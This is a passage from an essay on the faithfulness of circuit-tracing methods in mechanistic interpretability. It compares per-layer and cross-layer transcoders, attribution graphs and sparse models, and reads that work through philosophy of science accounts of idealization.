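The steering results show that the verb features have real effects in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph probably omits something important, but they don't show that the rest of the per-layer account is right. Lange and colleagues concede that the model might use a shallow lookup here, and that some of the structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. The two transcoders also came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain some of the difference between the graphs.

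One fix is to penalize the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that writing to N layers incurs N times the penalty. A commenter on the original post tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

Another commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply defending the post was that two mechanisms can give the same output for every input and still work differently. For example, a model could multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, and a researcher who wants to know how it multiplies needs to tell these apart.

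Interventions on the original model can expose a skipped step, but only if a researcher tests for connections that are absent from the graph. In the toy network, suppressing one of the lookup features would change the final answer as predicted whether or not the second layer recomputes its output, so the experiment would seem to succeed either way. Only a change to e, f, g or h would reveal the missing step, and the cross-layer graph gives a researcher no reason to make one.

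### A replication on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a real model but a task that others had already studied. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 small that lower the logits of years before the start of a war and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers, then measured each feature's contribution for about 100 different start years.

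Few of the features they describe compare years as cleanly as the neurons do. The strongest contributor to "18" would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributes only when the start year is 1711, and one promotes small numbers. In ordinary text, the feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

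Goodfire regards the study largely as a successful replication, since it used the transcoder to find relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the earlier work. The differences are only weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Many imprecise features can add up to a precise comparison, and choosing features from a single prompt about 1711 favours those specific to that year. Dunefsky and colleagues, who used all 100 start years, found features that looked more like comparisons. Goodfire also measured only each feature's direct contribution to the logits, leaving out its effects through later features.

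Here too, one can treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on GPT-2. But interventions are a poor way to tell whether the model has a separate component for 1711. Suppressing the feature on that prompt will remove whatever it contributed, and the feature is already off on most other prompts.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. They cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Attribution graphs instead show lookup features for particular pairs of digits. Each graph also describes how the model handled only one sum, such as 57 + 39, so a rule for all sums is easy to miss.

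Olah distinguishes unfaithfulness from a lack of simplicity, where an accurate explanation is harder to understand because it uses many separate features instead of one geometric rule. The addition graphs may be an example. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show roughly the same method as the rotation account, divided into more and less precise parts. They also found important features that the rotation account doesn't cover, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

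### How much the interventions can establish

Lindsey and colleagues accept that the indirect effects in a graph may not exist in the original model. Their successful interventions are much stronger evidence than the graphs alone, but many worked only at unusually high strengths. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest of the model continues to support the original answer.

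Birardi and Paulo tested labelled features on a larger scale, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B. They let attention change, which avoids some of the results that constrained patching guarantees. In one experiment, they started from prompts about cities in the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the features for the original place, and amplified those for Dallas, Texas, or Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 38 of the 49 states with the hand-labelled features from the Dallas graph, and for 40 with automatically labelled features. Random features from the same layers never changed the answer to Austin, and features chosen by influence alone did so for at most 6 states.

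This is strong evidence that the labels pick out features with the expected effects on the original model, but weaker evidence for the order of steps in the graph. For each pair of places, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, searched for an intervention strength that worked, and counted the best result. Some of the successes may have come from amplifying "Austin" features directly, which would not require the model to identify Texas first.

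## Is the sequence one model made more realistic, or several partial models?

A per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder gave conflicting accounts of how the same language model handled the MIT licence. If researchers want a single explanation, at least one account needs correcting, but if each account serves its own purpose, they might reasonably keep both. The same choice arises for the whole line of work since 2021. McMullin and Weisberg each describe one of these options, but neither was writing about neural networks, so applying their ideas to circuits goes beyond their texts.

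### Galilean idealization

McMullin's 1985 paper, as Bakshi summarizes it, distinguishes two ways of simplifying. In construct idealization, scientists simplify their description of an object. In causal idealization, they simplify the situation itself, usually by experiment, so that they can study one cause at a time. Galileo had no vacuum, so he studied falling bodies in the setting with the least resistance he could find and assumed that they would behave much the same way in a vacuum.

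Circuits researchers have simplified either the network they study or their description of it. Elhage and colleagues trained networks without MLP layers, while Ameisen and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Haiku unchanged and treated its attention patterns as fixed in their description.

A construct idealization can be formal or material. In a formal one, scientists simplify or omit something they know to be relevant, as with frozen attention. In a material one, they leave part of the object unspecified for now, as in McMullin's example of Rutherford's model of the atom. An error node is similar because it marks where researchers can't yet say what the model computed, although the missing part may well matter to the answer.

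Scientists can later correct a good Galilean idealization, and they can see how from the model. In an example from Saatsi's *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (2015), a simple model of a pendulum ignores friction and air resistance. Its equation adds up forces, so it is clear where the missing terms belong. McMullin counts it against a model if it needs ad hoc repairs, such as changing a constant until the predictions fit the data. He argues that principled corrections succeed because the original model was roughly right about the structure of the object.

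Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, read McMullin as requiring only that scientists be able to make the corrections in a principled way. On Weisberg's stricter version, the ultimate goal is a complete representation, and an idealization loses its justification once scientists can do without it.

The Galilean reading of the circuits work needs four premises:

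1. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers to make the problem manageable, and saw this as a fault to correct.
2. Later researchers restored what was missing, with transcoders for the MLP layers and QK attributions for attention.
3. Each new method still explains what the earlier ones explained.
4. Each correction removes a distortion without adding new ones.

If all four hold, the 2021 and 2025 methods are early and late versions of one model, and the remaining errors are problems to fix in the next version.

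### Were the corrections of the right kind?

Elhage and colleagues said they planned to correct the omission, but it is less clear that the corrections came from their framework. Path expansion fails at the neuron's nonlinear function, and the edges of an attribution graph are the same expansion with features as new end points. QK attributions put features into a formula that the 2021 paper had applied to tokens. But researchers could not use that formula to find the features, and needed separate work on superposition and sparse autoencoders to do so.

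McMullin's standard may be too demanding even for physics. His favourite example was the development of Bohr's model of the atom, including Sommerfeld's relativistic version. Samuel Schindler's *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* (2017) concludes that this history does not support McMullin's account of de-idealization. A cleaner case, which Schindler takes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, is Newton's work on the planets, where anyone who understood the early version could have expected the later changes. Newton first held the sun fixed, then let the sun and planets move around a common centre of gravity. He also treated them first as points, then as balls.

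### What each step kept and lost

Sommerfeld's version also kept what Bohr's had explained. Luo and Chua point out that Sommerfeld's model reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves much more slowly than light. Do the methods of 2025 likewise reduce to those of 2021 when the network has no MLP layers?

Take a one-layer attention-only network and draw its attribution graph. There are no transcoder features or error nodes, so the edges run straight from the prompt's tokens to the outputs. Ignoring normalization and the subtraction of the average logit, a head's contribution to the edge from token t_j to a possible next token y is

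A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E)_{y, t_j}

This is an entry of the head's OV table from 2021, multiplied by the attention weight A_ij. The graph has no QK table because it treats A_ij as a recorded number.

QK attributions supply the missing half. If each token's embedding counts as a feature with an activation of 1, the term for tokens m and n is

f_mᵀ W_QK f_n = (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E)_{mn}

which is an entry of the 2021 QK table. The two methods of 2025 together therefore recover the whole 2021 account of a one-layer model, while the original attribution graphs recover only half of it. This is why those graphs lost the explanation of induction.

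In practice, however, Kamath and colleagues had to give up transcoders to get QK attributions, so they could explain attention again but lost the linear connections through the MLP layers. The complete replacement models of 2026 cover both kinds of layer in one graph, but their substitute heads may produce attention patterns through different mechanisms than the original heads. The third premise therefore holds mathematically, but not for every method as researchers used it.

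The table lists what each stage leaves out, what it may misrepresent, and what it explains.

| Stage | Leaves out | Distorts | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only toy models, 2021 | MLP layers | Larger models, when the toy network stands in for them | Where heads attend and what they carry |
| Indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, 2022 | What the MLP layers contribute | Differences between prompts, which a single circuit may blend | Which heads pass on which information |
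| Per-layer transcoders, 2024 | How heads determine where to attend | The work of the neurons, which sparse features replace | How features in different MLP layers connect |
| Attribution graphs, March 2025 | How heads determine where to attend; inactive features; the causes of errors | Steps that a cross-layer transcoder merges; attention after an intervention | The main routes from a prompt to one answer |
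| QK attributions, July 2025 | Token position; most of the competition between tokens | MLP steps, which the attributions only approximate | Which features make a head attend to a token |
| Complete replacement models, 2026 | Whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce | Possibly the reasons why heads attend | MLP and attention steps in one graph |

Every row of the table has an entry in the "Distorts" column, so the fourth premise is false as stated. New methods removed old distortions but introduced others, such as the altered causal structure of cross-layer transcoders.

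### Why restoring a part changes the rest

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, would not find this surprising. They argue, mostly with examples from economics, that scientists can rarely run an idealization backwards. Following Marcel Boumans, they distinguish factors that a model treats as absent, as negligible or as constant. Circuits research has examples of each, and they are hard to restore for different reasons:

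- The toy models treated MLP layers as absent. Adding an absent factor can change the parts already in the model. Once there are MLP layers, most heads read features that don't correspond to single tokens, so the token tables of 2021 lose much of their meaning.
- Pruned graphs treat weak nodes as negligible. Small factors can matter when they add up, which is why heavier pruning lowered the completeness score.
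- Frozen attention treats the attention patterns as constant. To restore the variation, researchers need an account of how each pattern responds to changes in the features, including competition between tokens.

Knuuttila and Morgan also observe that a model fitted to one situation may have to become more idealized again before it fits another. The local replacement model is an extreme case, since for each new prompt researchers have to discard the recorded attention patterns and error terms and start again from the general transcoder.

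Defenders of the Galilean reading can weaken the fourth premise. Luo and Chua accept that a correction may introduce new idealizations if scientists can show where the simpler model is reliable. They call for piecemeal checks, and circuits researchers have made some. Baroni and colleagues did so for normalization, and Ameisen and colleagues did so for the local replacement model.

Luo and Chua also cite John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when scientists remove the idealizations. Some claims about circuits fail this test. For example, the features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt seem mostly irrelevant to the model's answer when attention is frozen, but not once the attention heads can respond.

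Even the weaker version assumes that the successive models represent the same thing. Bohr and Sommerfeld both studied the hydrogen atom, whereas circuits researchers moved from two-layer networks to GPT-2 and then to Haiku. The transcoder's error was nearly twice as large for Haiku as for the 18-layer research model. Haiku is a more complicated target, so this doesn't show that the method got worse, but distortion has not steadily decreased. The Galilean reading describes researchers' aims and the relations between their formulas better than it describes their results so far.

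### Several models with trade-offs

Weisberg, in a passage that Rohwer and Rice quote, defines multiple-models idealization as building several related but incompatible models, each with its own claims about the causes of a phenomenon. Its distinguishing feature is "not expecting a single best model to be generated". Scientists use several models because the qualities they want in a model conflict. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966, for example, that making a model more precise makes it less general. Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which forecasts with three models that contradict one another, because together they predict the weather better than any one of them does.

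The circuits work fits the account of several partial models only if researchers use incompatible models of the same network, each model is better than the others for some purpose, and no future model can be best for all of those purposes. It does not fit merely because researchers have several unfinished models.

The two transcoders give incompatible accounts of how Gemma handles the MIT licence, as the "several partial models" reading requires. One suggests that Gemma relies on general grammar, the other that it recites from memory. But Lange and colleagues present the conflict as evidence that cross-layer transcoders go wrong, not as two useful perspectives. Researchers who wanted several models for their own sake would have less reason to decide which account is right.

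There is better evidence that different methods suit different purposes. The fixed weights between transcoder features hold for every prompt, but many connect features that are never active together. A local replacement model avoids this problem but applies to only one prompt. This trade-off resembles Levins's conflict between generality and precision. Cross-layer transcoders give short paths that people can follow, while per-layer transcoders may preserve steps that the shorter paths skip. Anthropic's recent system cards also rely on sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which can flag a problem without tracing its causes.

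It is hardest to show that these trade-offs are permanent. Researchers may be accepting them only until a better method arrives, which would make the situation Galilean after all. Much of their behaviour suggests this. Ameisen and colleagues listed the missing account of attention as a limitation, Kamath and colleagues tried to supply it, and OpenMOSS then combined substitutes for both kinds of layer. Having to choose between explaining attention and keeping linear paths through the MLP layers seems to be a temporary technical obstacle.

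The conflict between completeness and readability is different, because a graph with every node and edge would be too large for a person to understand, however accurate the transcoder was. Better features could reduce the number of nodes, but if the model's computation involves thousands of relevant parts, a short explanation has to omit most of them. People will then need different explanations for different purposes, even if researchers can derive them all from one complete model. This claim is weaker than Weisberg's, because these explanations need not contradict each other.

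Walmsley argues in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that Weisberg's category misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way scientists use many models together. Several imperfect models can also be used to check each other. Levins suggested that a result is more trustworthy if models with different simplifying assumptions agree on it. Saatsi similarly argues that false assumptions in a single model do less harm if scientists could have made different ones and still had the same success.

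By this standard, the link from cities to states looks fairly secure. It appeared in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder and in Gemma 2 2B, and Arora and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons. This agreement makes a transcoder artifact less likely, although it doesn't confirm every step in any one model, since the three models are different. The repeated exchange between Denmark and Copenhagen features has less support, because it appeared with per-layer transcoders but not with a cross-layer one.

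### Leaving out what makes no difference

A minimalist would not try to restore every missing part. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, ignores collisions between molecules. At low pressure this changes almost nothing, so adding the collisions would only obscure the causes that matter. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains how physicists can check this with a more detailed equation, the virial equation:

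PV = nRT (1 + B n/V + C n²/V² + …)

Here P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant, while B and C describe interactions between molecules. As the gas becomes thinner, n/V approaches zero and the extra terms vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law.

This standard applies to one behaviour at a time. Leaving out MLP layers meets it for the synthetic matching task, where they were unnecessary for induction, but not for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where removing the first MLP layer alone badly damages performance. Freezing attention may meet it on the Dallas prompt but does not on "Aunt Sally", where the omitted correction can be a feature's whole effect.

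As a warning, Sullivan cites a 2021 model in which the Dutch health institute RIVM assumed that nitrogen pollution spread only 5 kilometres from roads but much further from farms. The assumption saved computation but shifted blame from roads to farms, and RIVM later removed it. Freezing attention can misplace credit in a similar way, because it leaves out the features that made a head attend where it did.

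Sullivan discusses explainable AI, not circuits. That broader field includes methods for showing which inputs mattered to a decision. One of these, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Sullivan argues that falsehood alone does not discredit such methods, since successful sciences idealize all the time. She thinks critics should ask what purpose the distortion serves and whether it affects anything relevant to that purpose. She finds that leading methods often fail this test. The same questions apply to attribution graphs, which also give a nearly linear account of one output. A pruned diagram that leaves out an error node may be fine for suggesting an experiment but misleading as evidence that a model is safe.

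Some toy models in this field don't represent any particular system. Rohwer and Rice argue that Weisberg's three kinds of idealization leave out such cases, and propose a fourth, "hypothetical pattern idealization". Their example is the Hawk-Dove game from evolutionary biology, in which some animals fight over a resource and others retreat. The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and biologists don't use it to describe any real species. It shows that natural selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in fights, which some biologists had thought impossible without selection between groups.

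*Toy Models of Superposition* similarly shows that training can make a network store more features than it has dimensions. The hand-built network of Lange and colleagues shows that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step in the network's computation. Making these toy networks more realistic would not necessarily improve them, because they are meant to show what is possible. Researchers need other evidence to find out how often the same things happen in Haiku.

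### Changing the target

Another response is to train language models that need less idealization. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They kept both the attention and the MLP layers. For each of several simple tasks with Python code, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when they replaced everything else with its average activation.

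One task was to close a quotation with the matching mark, single or double. In the circuit for this task, an early MLP layer produces one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Researchers can read all of this from the model's own neurons and weights, including why the head attends where it does. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

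Studying a sparse model directly avoids the distortions of a transcoder because nothing replaces part of the model. But the explanation applies only to that sparse model, and as with the attention-only models of 2021, distortion can arise when someone uses the simple network to represent an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues reported early attempts to connect the two by training maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. These maps bring back the problem of faithfulness, since the two models might still work differently.

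If developers deployed sparse models directly, they would not need such a map. But sparse models take much more compute than ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are therefore good for studying complete circuits, but studying them is not yet a way to explain the models people use.

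### Is there one right way to divide a model?

Both the Galilean and the minimalist readings assume that researchers can tell a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, doubts that this is usually possible. He says the idea assumes that the relevant causes in the real system can be separated from the irrelevant ones, that the model's true parts can be separated from its false parts, and that the true parts correspond to the relevant causes. He argues that many of the best scientific models don't meet these conditions because their idealizations distort almost everything at once.

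Rice criticizes mechanistic modelling in general and does not discuss circuits, but attribution graphs are a good test of his argument. Error nodes contain everything the transcoder failed to reproduce, but they cannot fully separate the false part of the model from the true part, because the features themselves can be distorted. In Olah's toy transcoder, a memorized example gave an error of zero and still connected an input to the wrong output.

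Rice argues instead that a thoroughly distorted model can still explain its target if the two share the right patterns of dependence, even when those patterns hold for very different reasons. This might be enough for an engineer who wants to know which feature to suppress, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know how the language model reaches its answer, because the researcher needs to know why those patterns hold in the language model.

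Two recent papers address mechanistic interpretability directly and reach opposite conclusions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for one true division of a network into parts. They think researchers should choose parts according to what they want to understand, predict or control. Biologists, similarly, study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating only one level as real. Williams and colleagues give the example of feature splitting, which looks like a defect if there is one correct list of features, but may not be one if coarse and fine lists serve different purposes.

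Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has a single underlying explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs, which they call its "ur-explanation". It consists of the computations the network performs on the representations it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches these computations, not just the network's outputs. If this view is right, rival transcoders can both be useful, but where they disagree about the computations, at least one is wrong.

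The two views are partly about different things, since an algorithm could have one correct account and still have several useful summaries. Pluralism also doesn't make every transcoder acceptable, because Williams and colleagues also want explanations that support successful interventions. The cross-layer graph for the MIT licence left out features that changed Gemma's answer, which is a fault on either view.

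Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition of faithfulness compares the activations that an explanation gives at each layer with those of the network. In the hand-built network of Lange and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder's lookup table reproduced the output of both layers. The lookup table is therefore perfectly faithful if we compare layer outputs, but not if we compare the individual units that produce them. To apply the definition, researchers must first decide which parts of the network to compare, and Williams and colleagues say that this decision depends on the researchers' purpose.
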